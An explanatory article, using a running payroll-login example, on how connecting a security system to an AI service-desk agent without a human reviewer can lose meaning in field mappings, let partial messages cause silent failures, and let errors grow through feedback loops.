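# Risks of connecting two AI systems with no person in between

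## What does it mean to connect two AI systems with no person in between?

Two AI-driven systems are connected with no person in between when the second acts on the first one's output before anybody has read it. An AI-driven system is software in which a model, usually a language model, interprets inputs or chooses actions. If it can also act through tools, for example by editing a record or sending an email, it is an agent. Organisations have begun to connect such systems so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, at a point called the handoff. In older arrangements, a person usually read the first system's output, worked out what it meant and typed something into the second.

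A common case joins a security system to a service desk. Security systems detect or respond to threats, for example by raising alerts, isolating machines or disabling accounts. The service desk is where employees take a forgotten password or a broken laptop, and it keeps its work in tickets. A ticket is a record of one piece of work, with fields such as description, priority, owner and status. The ticketing system is the software that stores tickets and routes them. Some of the handling is already automatic: in ServiceNow's *Playbook for Failed Login Manual*, which covers one kind of security ticket, the software adds a note to the ticket, moves it to a state named Analysis and checks whether the affected user's account is active. (Airlines and concert halls issue tickets of another kind. A similar problem arises when a buyer's agent books a seat from a seller's agent, but "ticketing" here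 mainly means the service desk.)

Two programs exchange messages through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that one program accepts from another. A security system might send the ticketing system a request to create a ticket, with the fields already filled in. Both systems need a schema, which is an agreed set of fields and permitted values. If the security system grades alerts from "low" to "high" and the ticketing system grades tickets from 5 to 1, somebody also has to write a field mapping, the rules that convert one system's fields and values into the other's.

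### One suspicious login, handled twice

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account with the correct password through Tor, a browser that hides where its user is connecting from. Microsoft uses this kind of sign-in to test its own products. Its Entra software, which checks passwords, lets the user in. A companion product detects the Tor connection and alerts Sentinel, the security system, which opens an incident. The response depends on the playbook, a stored list of steps that the software runs when an incident opens.

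A Microsoft tutorial describes the version with a person. The playbook opens a ticket in a system such as ServiceNow, posts a message in the security team's chat channel and emails the details to a senior network administrator and a security administrator. The email has two buttons, Block and Ignore, and the playbook waits for the administrators to choose one. If they choose Block, it sends commands to disable the user's account and to make the firewall block the address that the login came from. If they choose Ignore, it closes the incident and the ticket.

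The human work happens during the wait. An administrator might look up whether the clerk is travelling, or just telephone. In security vendor Palo Alto Networks' playbook for suspicious logins, the user's manager can confirm whether the login was genuine, which helps the analyst tell an attack from a false alarm.

The version without a person starts the same way but sends no email. In the Tor test, the playbook blocks the user once Sentinel opens the incident.

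Both playbooks are fixed scripts that somebody wrote in advance and could read through before switching them on. The newer arrangement puts an agent on the receiving side. ServiceNow sells AI "specialists" for service desks, and Techzine reports that these no longer follow scripts. A specialist has access to systems just as a human employee does. It analyses the problem, fixes it and documents the fix, and it can transfer cases it cannot resolve to a human at the next level.

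In the most important version of the running example, the security system writes a high-priority ticket saying that a payroll clerk's account was used from an anonymous network and the password may have been stolen. The service desk's agent processes the text, selects the tool that disables accounts, uses it, adds a note and closes the ticket. Disabling the account is a write action, meaning that it changes something rather than just reading it. The clerk finds out when the payroll screen stops loading. No person read the ticket or wrote a rule for this case.

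### The two main protocols

Engineers used to write custom code for every such connection. Two open protocols now replace much of it, and both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. In the running example, it could link the service desk's agent to the tool that disables accounts. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The largest revision since launch came out on 28 July 2026. It tightened the rules for authorisation, made it easier to spread requests over many servers, and guaranteed developers at least twelve months between a feature's formal retirement and its removal, according to McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to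 Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). Vendors of ticketing systems have used MCP to open their products to outside AI. Sharma, in *The Atlassian Rovo MCP Server now includes JSM tools!*, announced that AI assistants could create, acknowledge and resolve alerts in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service-desk product.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects one agent to another. Google announced it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 as a release candidate. An exchange begins when the asking agent fetches the other's Agent Card, a structured description of what that agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a message, and the other agent either answers at once or opens a task, which moves through fixed states such as "working", "completed"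 and "rejected". The asking agent receives the results, but not the reasoning or tools used to produce them.

Agents can delegate tasks in this way "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation counts more than 150 organisations as backers, but this figure doesn't measure live connections. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), companies including ServiceNow and Atlassian use A2A to connect workflows across their products, so the service-desk end of the running example already has a supported way to connect. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the protocol to shopping, where a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent deal with each other from product search to delivery.

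Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists seven further protocols and projects, some with overlapping functions, and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter calling the situation a "land grab".

Both MCP and A2A allow a person to be involved but don't require it. According to the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a person should always be able to refuse when a model tries to use a tool. But in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, and the same passage lets developers build whatever interaction they like. The July revision made it more practical to ask a person for input. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a server can now reply that it needs input, send a token that marks where it stopped, and resume when the answer arrives, without holding a connection open while an operator decides.

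A2A has a similar pause, with one state for missing information and another for missing credentials. The task resumes when the side that requested it supplies what is missing. That side may itself be an agent, so a task can stop for approval, receive it and continue with no person involved.

### Where the person stands

Organisations place people at the handoff in three ways, and a simple test tells them apart: what happens while everyone is at lunch?

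A process may have a human checkpoint, where a person must read and approve each action before it continues. The email with the Block and Ignore buttons is an example. If nobody presses a button, the clerk's account stays open.

A person may instead watch and be able to intervene. Suppose the playbook posted to the chat channel, waited ten minutes and then disabled the account unless an analyst objected. If the analysts were all at lunch and missed the message, the playbook would disable the account.

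In the last arrangement, no person is involved before the action takes effect. Microsoft's Defender has a function called automatic attack disruption, which can disable accounts and isolate devices by itself. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff can review these actions later and re-enable an account once they have finished investigating. That is useful, but by then the clerk whose account was disabled has already lost access.

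Product labels are a poor guide to which arrangement an organisation has. In Defender's settings, Microsoft recommends the level "Full", under which the software remediates threats automatically. At the level below it, "Semi", attack disruption also needs no manual approval. Descriptions of ServiceNow's 2026 launch differ on human involvement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *ServiceNow just unveiled an AI workforce that can run your entire company*, describes AI specialists that complete whole processes without human intervention, including the triage of security incidents. Channel Post MEA's *ServiceNow Launches New AI Specialists to Power Its Autonomous Workforce* describes the security specialists as investigating and containing incidents "with humans-in-the-loop". Both descriptions could be accurate for different steps, but a buyer would have to check each write action in the process to find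 out.

### What the person did at the handoff

The administrator's only official task in the running example is to press Block or Ignore, but a person at that point does five jobs. Most of them were unplanned and arose because the process pauses there.

1. Interpreting the message. A Tor login on a payroll account may mean a thief, or it may mean a clerk who likes privacy software. The administrator supplies the context that the ticket lacks. Microsoft gives a neat case of what happens otherwise: if an organisation has a second automation that regularly checks that all active employees have working accounts, it may switch an account back on while the attack is still under way. A person who found that account disabled would probably have asked why.

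2. Filtering out bad cases. Some tickets are false alarms, some are duplicates, and a stranger may have written one to mislead the agent. Security staff have doubts about leaving this job to software. In Bromiley (2026), *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 49% of practitioners had confidence in AI to classify threats without human involvement, but only 30% had confidence in it to confirm that a threat was real.

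3. Limiting the pace. A person can read only so many tickets in an hour. This human bottleneck, the limit that the pace of human work sets on how many actions a process can take, is a nuisance on an ordinary day. On the day a faulty update makes the security system flag four hundred employees, it is what keeps most of them at work, because the administrator becomes suspicious somewhere around the tenth email. An essay published by O'Reilly makes a neighbouring argument about the manual work of joining systems together, which its author regards as a "natural brake" that A2A has removed.

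4. Checking authority. Privilege is what an account or agent may read or change, and the service desk's agent needs a good deal of it to be any use. Whether the agent can disable an account is a different question from whether this sender may ask for it, for this account. The administrator would hesitate if the ticket named the finance director. Software can make the same check only if the message carries the facts, and it may not: when the data company Eon put A2A into production, its engineers found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* recounts.

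5. Being answerable. The click on Block has a name attached, and the clerk's manager can go and ask that person for reasons. The O'Reilly essay opens with a team that is three weeks into production and trying to find out which agent authorised a $50,000 payment at two in the morning.

A person at the handoff can do all five jobs, but won't always do them well. A tired administrator who presses Block on everything, for example, does the first four badly or not at all. Without a person there, none of the five gets done unless somebody builds another way to do them.

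### Why organisations take the person out

One reason to connect the systems directly is speed. If the login is a thief's, the thief has access to the payroll system for as long as the email goes unread. An administrator's time also costs far more than a model's, and large organisations get more alerts than their staff can read.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful evidence on why teams build agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Asked why they built them, 80% cited productivity and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, while only 12% cited reducing risk. The interviewed teams reported that agents that take minutes to complete a task are still ten times faster than the human baseline. Vendors report larger gains. ServiceNow told Lichtenberg that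 its own AI service-desk specialist resolves cases 99% faster than human agents, and that one energy company had cut the time it takes to contain a threat by 97%. ServiceNow sells the product, and its speed figures don't show whether cases were resolved correctly.

The best figures on general AI adoption come from the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which has no commercial interest in the results. It found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive.

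Security teams are further along, though estimates vary with the question asked. ISC2 (2025), a non-profit association of security professionals, surveyed 436 of them and found that 30% worked in teams that had integrated AI security tools. A survey by the SANS Institute (2026), a training company, put active use of AI in security strategy at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier. Vendors including Google and Microsoft sponsored that survey. According to Bromiley's account of the same survey, 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI in place call their deployment fully autonomous.

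None of these figures measures handoffs between two AI systems. The closest evidence is a survey by Pan and colleagues, in which about 8% of deployed agents (five of 67) mainly served other software, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, four months before A2A had a stable version, so the share that mainly serves other software may well be higher now.

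## What does a common format guarantee, and what can still be lost?

A common format guarantees that the receiving system can read a message, but not that both systems interpret it the same way. Suppose the security system sends "severity: 4" to a ticketing system that accepts any whole number from 0 to 6 in that field. The message goes through, but 4 might mean that the incident could do a lot of harm, that it will take a lot of work to clean up, or that someone should deal with it immediately. People have to agree on the meaning separately, when they write the definitions and the field mapping.

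Software can check a message's form almost instantly by comparing it with a list of rules, but it has no such list for meaning. For example, an income figure has the same form whether a person earned that amount in one fortnight or it is a yearly total divided by 26. Confusing the two led an Australian welfare scheme to demand money from people who owed nothing.

### What the security formats cover

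The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, is a format for recording security events such as a login, a blocked file or an alert. Its stated aim is to give analysts "a common language for threat detection and investigation", whichever vendor's product the data came from. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* gives an example of why that helps. An employee logs in on a laptop in San Francisco at 10 a.m., and the same employee's account reaches a cloud resource from New York at 10:02. Each event looks ordinary by itself, so an analyst will suspect a leaked password only after comparing the two records.

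A shared format also saves a lot of work. If ten products each have their own format and all need to exchange data, engineers have to write 90 one-way translations. With a common format they need 20, one into it and one out of it for each product.

Every OCSF message belongs to an event class, which is a set of fields for one kind of event. Agbabian (2024), the project's white paper, divides each class's fields into required, recommended and optional. A validator, the program that checks messages against the schema, reports an error if a required field is missing, a value has the wrong type (such as text instead of a number) or a value that should come from a fixed list isn't on it. Some classes also require at least one field from a group, such as an IP address or a hostname. But the validator generally ignores missing recommended fields. The schema requires few fields by design, because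 different products record different details of the same event.

Even a required field may hold nothing useful. Every fixed list includes 0 for "Unknown" and 99 for "Other". A sender that lacks a required value sends "Unknown", and the message is still valid. A sender whose value doesn't fit the list sends "Other" and puts its own label in a neighbouring text field. A mapping rule that reads only the number will miss that label. Data with no place in the schema can go into an optional field called "unmapped", or the sender can leave it out.

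Organisations use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, to share what they know about threats. A STIX message consists of objects and the relationships between them. An "indicator" object might hold an internet address to watch for, and a relationship might link it to a particular piece of malware. The sender can add a confidence score from 0 to 100 but doesn't have to. In the running example, another company could use STIX to warn that criminals had been using the address behind the payroll clerk's login, while OCSF would record the login itself and the incident that followed.

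Neither format was built to run a service desk, which needs fields for organising work rather than describing threats. STIX 2.1 has an incident object, but it is a placeholder with no fields for status or priority. OCSF comes closer, with an object for tickets in systems like ServiceNow and Jira. According to lmodel's *Class*, an unofficial rendering of the schema, that object has a title, type, status, identifier and link, but no priority or owner. OCSF puts those on the security incident instead.

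Some of OCSF's backers claim more for it than this. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, by the Amazon manager who led the project's founding, says that AI "doesn't misinterpret data" in this format because the definitions are consistent and the data types unambiguous. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release* likewise credits the format with capturing "the full semantics of security information". Splunk is right that a lot gets lost when tools share no good schema, but Agbabian's white paper doesn't support the stronger claim. The white paper allows some fields to change meaning from one event class to another, and no schema can make a sender fill in a field the way the receiver expects.

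The format is also still changing. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communication technology, to ratify it as an international standard by June 2026. ITU's work-programme entry for the draft, *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019), still listed it as under study when updated on 10 June 2026, with a new target of September 2027. A proposal from August, ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026), would align the draft with OCSF 1.9.0 and fix its catalogue of event classes. Two products can therefore both support OCSF but use different versions. This is a fairly small problem, because each message has to state its version and later versions are meant to stay compatible with earlier ones.

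### Mapping the payroll clerk's incident

In this example, the clerk is named Jordan Lee. The security system records the Tor login as an OCSF incident, and fixed rules turn it into a ticket. The service desk grades priority from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The table shows four of the rules, including one that applies only when the security system closes an incident.

| Security incident | Mapping rule | Ticket | Missing from the ticket |
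|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: High | High becomes 2 | Priority: 2 | Whether "high" referred to harm, effort or urgency |
| Confidence: Low | None, as the ticket has no such field | Nothing | The detection rule often flags harmless logins |
| User: jordan.lee | First initial plus surname | Affected user: jlee | Two employees fit that pattern |
| Status: Closed, verdict: Duplicate | Closed becomes Closed | Status: Closed | The original incident is still open |

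The first rule is probably the worst, although it looks the safest. Security staff generally use "severity" to mean how much harm an incident could do, while a ticket's priority sets the order of work. The two often go together, but a flaw that could do great harm can wait if it is in a server that nobody will switch on until March. A projector that breaks ten minutes before a board meeting needs fixing immediately, even though it harms nobody.

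Tenzir's *Incident Finding*, a data company's copy of the schema's incident fields, shows that OCSF has separate fields for these ideas. "Impact" is the magnitude of harm, "priority" is urgency, and "severity" is the effort and expense of dealing with the incident. But under the same definition of severity, larger numbers mean higher-impact events, and the description of the value High is "Action is required immediately". So an engineer who goes by the field's name will take severity as harm, one who reads the definition will take it as effort and expense, and one who reads only the list of values will take it as urgency. Severity is the only required field of the three, so it is the one a mapping is most likely to use.

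Copying priority to priority wouldn't settle the matter, because OCSF describes its priority grades by what has stopped working. High, for example, means that critical functionality or network access is interrupted, degraded or unusable. A stolen password doesn't interrupt anything, so none of the grades, read literally, fits the clerk's incident until the service desk's agent disables the account and payroll stops.

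Matching names can mislead in the same way. Many service desks calculate priority from urgency and impact, where "impact" usually means how many people or how much of the business a problem affects. Jordan Lee's problem affects one person, but OCSF's impact would rate the harm a thief could do with access to everybody's salary. If the mapping copies the harm rating, one clerk's problem looks like a company-wide outage to the service desk. If the service desk recalculates impact from the number of people affected, a possible payroll theft goes to the middle of the queue.

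OCSF defines the status "Closed" as "The incident is resolved and no further action is necessary". The reason for closing belongs in a separate field called the verdict, whose values include false positive, duplicate, and "disregard" for incidents that are unimportant or accidental. The status is required but the verdict is only recommended, so a security system can send a valid message that an incident is closed without indicating whether anybody fixed anything.

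The rule for names converts Jordan Lee's cloud username, "jordan.lee", to "jlee" for the payroll system. But Jordan's payroll username is "jlee2", because James Lee in the warehouse joined first and took "jlee". No validator could detect the error, since "jlee" is a real employee's username. The agent locks James out while the suspicious session carries on. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a related problem in one open-source project, where wrong user IDs caused agents to return other people's data.

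Airlines and border agencies have the same problem with travel tickets, since governments match travellers' records against security watch lists. Between late 2003 and 2006, US screening agencies referred tens of thousands of possible matches to the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the main US list. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that about half were the wrong person, mostly because of similar names. That figure is old and covers only referred matches, not all travellers. The US government later began collecting every air passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, which gives screeners more details to compare. A concert ticket often records only the buyer's name, and the buyer may have given the ticket to somebody else.

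### A valid message that leads to the wrong action

The rule for "closed" can do more damage than the wrong name. Suppose two detection rules respond to the Tor login, so the security system opens two incidents. The service desk's agent receives the first, picks the right account this time and disables it. An analyst then marks the second incident Closed, with the verdict Duplicate, because it repeats the first.

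The field mapping passes on the status and drops the verdict. The service desk now has a ticket about Jordan Lee's account with the status Closed. The agent routinely restores access once an incident is over, so it switches the account back on while the thief still has the password.

Nothing in this sequence would produce an error. The security system sent a valid message, the mapping followed its rules, the agent did its job, and the analyst was correct. A validator checks one message at a time, but this mistake is visible only when someone compares the two messages.

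A readable message can also be false. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of its models had been told in their instructions for security tests that their environment was a simulation. The models could read the instructions, but the instructions were wrong because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

### When a language model does the mapping

A language model could avoid some of these mistakes. Given the whole incident, it might read an analyst's note such as "dup of this morning's" and work out that closing the second incident doesn't mean the danger has passed. It can also use the labels that senders attach to the value Other, while a fixed rule can use them only if a programmer anticipated them.

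But fixed rules have the advantage of making the same mistake every time, so somebody can find the line that maps one system's "Closed" to the other's and fix it for every future ticket. A model has no such line to fix, and it may handle the same incident differently on different days. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence that it will pass again. Rehman and colleagues found that developers reported inconsistent outputs even when prompts, models and settings hadn't changed.

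Models also get the form wrong sometimes. Rehman and colleagues describe one case in which a managing agent passed a structured set of values to a tool that expected plain text, and another in which the first agent in a process occasionally sent malformed information to the others. A schema can catch such errors, and developers can force a model's output to fit the schema before it is sent.

Forcing the output to fit the format doesn't correct errors of meaning, and may make some harder to see. Suppose the security system sends "Unknown" for the user's location, and the ticket has a required field for it. A fixed rule would copy "Unknown" across or stop. A model might notice that payroll is in Leeds and write "Leeds". The ticket would then be complete and valid, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the location was a guess. Ordinary code can also fill in missing information wrongly. In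 another case from Rehman and colleagues, the context didn't reach an agent's tools, so the tools used built-in default values and the agents kept working on the wrong website. OCSF has an optional field for the original data as received, which at least lets somebody check later.

### When part of a message goes missing

The strongest evidence on losses between agents comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026). They used fault injection, which means deliberately damaging a system in a controlled way to see what happens. They built small teams of agents and put an interceptor between them that could delete, delay or change a message before the next agent read it. They left the models and their tools alone. For comparison, they also had the same teams do the same tasks with every message unchanged.

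The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran on three language models in turn, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family. With some additional experiments, the study included more than 29,000 executions.

The researchers arranged the agents in three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner gives the task to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the worker the task and gets the evidence back. The flat layout is the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

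The main experiment used six faults. One deleted an instruction before the worker received it. The other five affected the handoff of evidence: the message disappeared, missed its deadline, was replaced by an out-of-date one, arrived with altered content, or arrived readable but with parts missing. The last fault, which Zhou and colleagues call "partial content", is the closest to a field mapping that drops the verdict.

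Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4% changed something later in the process, and 80.2% ended with the task failing. In 1,457 executions, something went wrong partway through but the task still succeeded.

When no person is involved in a process, it matters a great deal whether a failure is immediately apparent. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the process continued after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and the task later failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault.

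| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence arrives | 10.0% |
| Instruction never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

The software detects when a message never arrives, because some agent is left waiting for it. But an agent that receives a message with part of its content missing still has something to work on, so it continues. Partial content alone caused 69.6% of all the silent failures.

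In one of the forum tasks, the worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the execution as a failure because the test required an answer backed by that evidence. The 76.2% therefore includes some correct answers, and someone who cares only about right answers could fairly call the rule strict. The rule makes more sense for a service desk. If the missing evidence is that Jordan Lee is travelling and uses Tor, an agent that disables accounts without it will be right only by luck.

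These percentages measure what tends to follow a fault, so they also don't measure how often an organisation's own messages will lose content. The researchers caused every fault themselves, and none of the tasks involved a security system passing tickets to a service desk.

Separate tests of network trouble were more reassuring. In 3,600 executions, the researchers disturbed the connection, for example by delaying or damaging packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The receiving agent showed none of the tracked symptoms in 36.0% of these executions, and damaged packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content. But resending a request after a problem reliably produced duplicates, which is one way a service desk could end up with two tickets for one login.

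### Why a second path helped

Under faults, teams in the flat layout completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% in the sequential layout and 3.2% in the hierarchical one.

When the interceptor deleted the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier, the sequential and hierarchical teams lost their only copy. The flat team's deciding agent still had a copy because it had an extra connection, directly to the worker. For this fault, switching from the sequential to the flat layout raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points, turning 584 failures into successes and causing no new failures. When the fault came before the worker had produced or received the information, neither route had anything to deliver, and the layouts' success rates differed by less than 0.7 points.

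The gap between 53% and 3% therefore depends a good deal on the design of the test. Five of the six faults hit the evidence handoff, where the flat layout has a spare route. That route carried a copy taken before the evidence reached the interceptor. A fault that reached both routes would have removed the advantage. In 1,408 matched cases with a broader mix of faults, switching to the flat layout still rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, a large benefit for one extra connection.

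Changing the language model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5% of the same cases. Even a better model can't use evidence it never receives. But the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might be more likely to notice a gap and ask about it.

Some teams recovered without a second route because their agents could fetch more data. In the website administration tasks, agents fetched information from the site in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 executions in which a result went missing during that loop. In 82 of them, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the loss came after the loop, as the final evidence was being passed on, the sequential and hierarchical teams could not fetch the data again, and none of them succeeded.

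The most harmful type of fault also varied with the task. In the flat layout, altered content ruined 99.6% of shopping tasks but only 3.1% of software repairs, while missing content ruined 53.0% of shopping tasks and all of the software repairs. An organisation that tests its connection with only one of these faults could easily conclude, wrongly, that the connection is safe.

The second path did much less to reduce silent failures. In a matched comparison, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential layout to 32.1% in the flat one, but the rate of silent failures fell only from 17.6% of executions to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up about half of all failures in the flat layout, compared with less than a fifth in the sequential one. Because silent failures give no warning, an organisation that added a second path might see the large drop in failures and reasonably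 think it had solved the problem.

In the running example, a second path would let the service desk's agent read the original incident in the security system as well as the ticket, so the agent could find the verdict that the mapping dropped. But if the security system had recorded the wrong user, both copies would contain the same error.

### What developers report, and what happens when agents argue

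In a study from October 2026, Rehman and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports and requests that had been resolved or abandoned) from 21 open-source projects. A language model filtered them and a researcher checked the results by hand, leaving 944 that concerned systems of several agents. Integration problems made up 6.7% of these and communication problems 2.6%. The researchers also identified 540 underlying causes, of which 10.4% were integration problems and 6.9% communication problems.

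Those shares look small partly because of how the researchers sorted the reports. They put 62 coordination and handoff problems under "orchestration", the largest category, which is more than twice the number of reports in the whole communication category. They put another 42 reports of agents losing shared context under memory. One reported cause, which most people would call a communication problem, was that the software misclassified events the next agent needed and filtered them out during the handoff.

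Bug reports also miss errors that nobody notices. If a tool crashes because it received the wrong type of value, someone reports it quickly, but a ticket marked "Closed" that should have been marked "Closed as duplicate" may never be reported. The study by Rehman and colleagues is therefore good evidence that handoffs break in ordinary use, but poor evidence of how often they break without anyone noticing.

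Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates in which agents discussed a question over several rounds and settled on a wrong answer. In 94.9% of the debates, the agents failed to recover from or correct a mistake, and in 83.4% they reached agreement in a flawed way, for example too early. A debate could have both problems.

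When the researchers examined 500 debates that had ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error too, so errors alone didn't distinguish the failed debates from the successful ones. The clearest difference was in how often agents misunderstood the question. They stuck with a wrong framing in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. This suggests that a second system may not catch the first one's misreading, although debating exam-style questions differs from a security system filling in a ticket, and many of the models were small.

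On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting these agents look up information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. If that carries over to the service desk, having a second agent read the same ticket would help little, and letting the first agent look at the original login record would help much more.

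## When does an error grow as it passes between systems?

An error grows when it returns to the system it came from. If the field mapping turns Jordan Lee into James Lee, the service desk's agent locks out the wrong employee, but if that error never returns, it affects only one account, however long it takes anyone to notice.

An error can grow when the receiving system also sends information back. Suppose the service desk sends its ticket updates to the security system, which had flagged the Tor login with low confidence. The agent disables Jordan's account and writes "compromised account, access removed" in the ticket. The security system imports the note, treats it as a second source confirming the first, raises its confidence to high and sends a more urgent ticket. The agent then disables Jordan's other accounts, although the only evidence is still the original login, which nobody has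 checked.

Whether an error grows as it passes round a loop between two systems depends on its size after each trip divided by its size before. The error shrinks if this ratio is below 1, stays the same size if it is 1, and grows exponentially if it stays above 1.

### Two service desks that answer each other

*Incident creation loop with other call system*, a ServiceNow forum post (Anne, 2017), describes two systems that kept opening incidents in response to each other's emails. In September 2017, an employee emailed an outside company and copied in the employee's own service desk. The company copied the service desk in on its reply. ServiceNow treated the reply as a request for help, opened an incident and emailed a notification to the company. The company's system treated the notification as a request for help, opened its own incident and emailed a notification back, so ServiceNow opened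 another incident. This went on all weekend, and staff found more than 500 incidents when they came in on Monday.

A similar loop started in October 2024 at a service desk that used TeamDynamix, another ticketing product, but this time on a working day. *Email reply loop with another helpdesk* (Moyle, 2024) reports that staff switched off the software that monitored the mailbox after about 30 tickets. Moyle feared the loop could have created thousands at night or on a weekend. The difference between 30 tickets and 500 probably had more to do with how soon a person looked than with the software.

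The two systems can also belong to the same company. BitGo's *Duplicate 'Case Received' Auto-Reply Loop* describes a loop between Salesforce, which holds customer records, and Freshdesk, a ticketing system. It produced hundreds of tickets that contained no customer problem, often one to three seconds apart. According to BitGo, the connection probably processed its own "Case Received" email as a new case. The loop left subject lines with "Case Received" repeated 15 times or more.

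It is hard to say how common such loops are. Moyle had used his product for five or six years without seeing one, but the University of Michigan's *Fixing Email Loops in TeamDynamix* is a standing procedure for technicians who find a ticket caught in one.

In the loops that Anne and Moyle describe, each automatic message caused exactly one more, so the tickets piled up at a steady rate. In *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, an internet standards document, Moore (2004) warns of a worse fault that programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message causes several more. If every message causes two more, the tenth round alone produces 1,024 messages.

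Moore's guidance would have stopped Anne's loop almost immediately. Under that guidance, an automatic responder should put a label called Auto-Submitted in the hidden header of its replies, and it should not reply to messages that carry the label. It should also reply to no more than one address, so that one message doesn't become several. But the label only works if one system adds it and the other checks for it, and Anne couldn't control the other company's software. She could block the company's emails, but that would also block its genuine requests.

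The guidance covers only email. Two agents connected through an API exchange no email headers, so somebody has to build an equivalent.

None of these accounts mentions a language model, and an agent might do better than a fixed rule. It could read "thank you for submitting a ticket" and work out that nobody needs help. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can also make repeats harder to catch. Conventional software can attach a key to each request so that the receiver recognises and discards repeats. When an agent tries again, its model writes the request from scratch, and the new version may differ enough that the old key no longer matches.

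### The $23 million book

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen kept watching the page and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

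Each rule makes sense by itself. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had a better reputation with buyers, so it could list the book at a higher price and, if anyone ordered it, buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. This fits the prices that Eisen recorded. He saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at this rate bring it to within $50 of its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 because somebody had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

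If the same rules had started again from $134.97, the price would have taken about 51 days to return to its peak. After ten days it would have been about $1,455, which is steep for a biology book but plausible for a rare edition, so the exponential growth would have been hard to notice early on, when it was easiest to stop.

Neither seller could have found the problem by inspecting its own rule. Given profnath's small discount, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, multiplying their two ratios would have given about 0.9966, and the price would have drifted towards zero. Eisen notes that neither algorithm had a "sanity check" on the prices it produced.

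### How much correction a loop needs

An error can grow in the sense that agents become more likely to accept a false claim as it passes between them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this much as an epidemiologist models an infection, following one false claim through a team of agents round by round. Each agent has an adoption probability, which is the chance that its latest output states the claim or depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it hasn't adopted it.

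Two numbers control how the probability changes:

- Transmission, written β, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim causes a given reader of its output to adopt it in the next round.
- Correction, written δ, is the share of the existing adoption probability that disappears each round, because agents forget the claim, correct themselves or run into an outside check.

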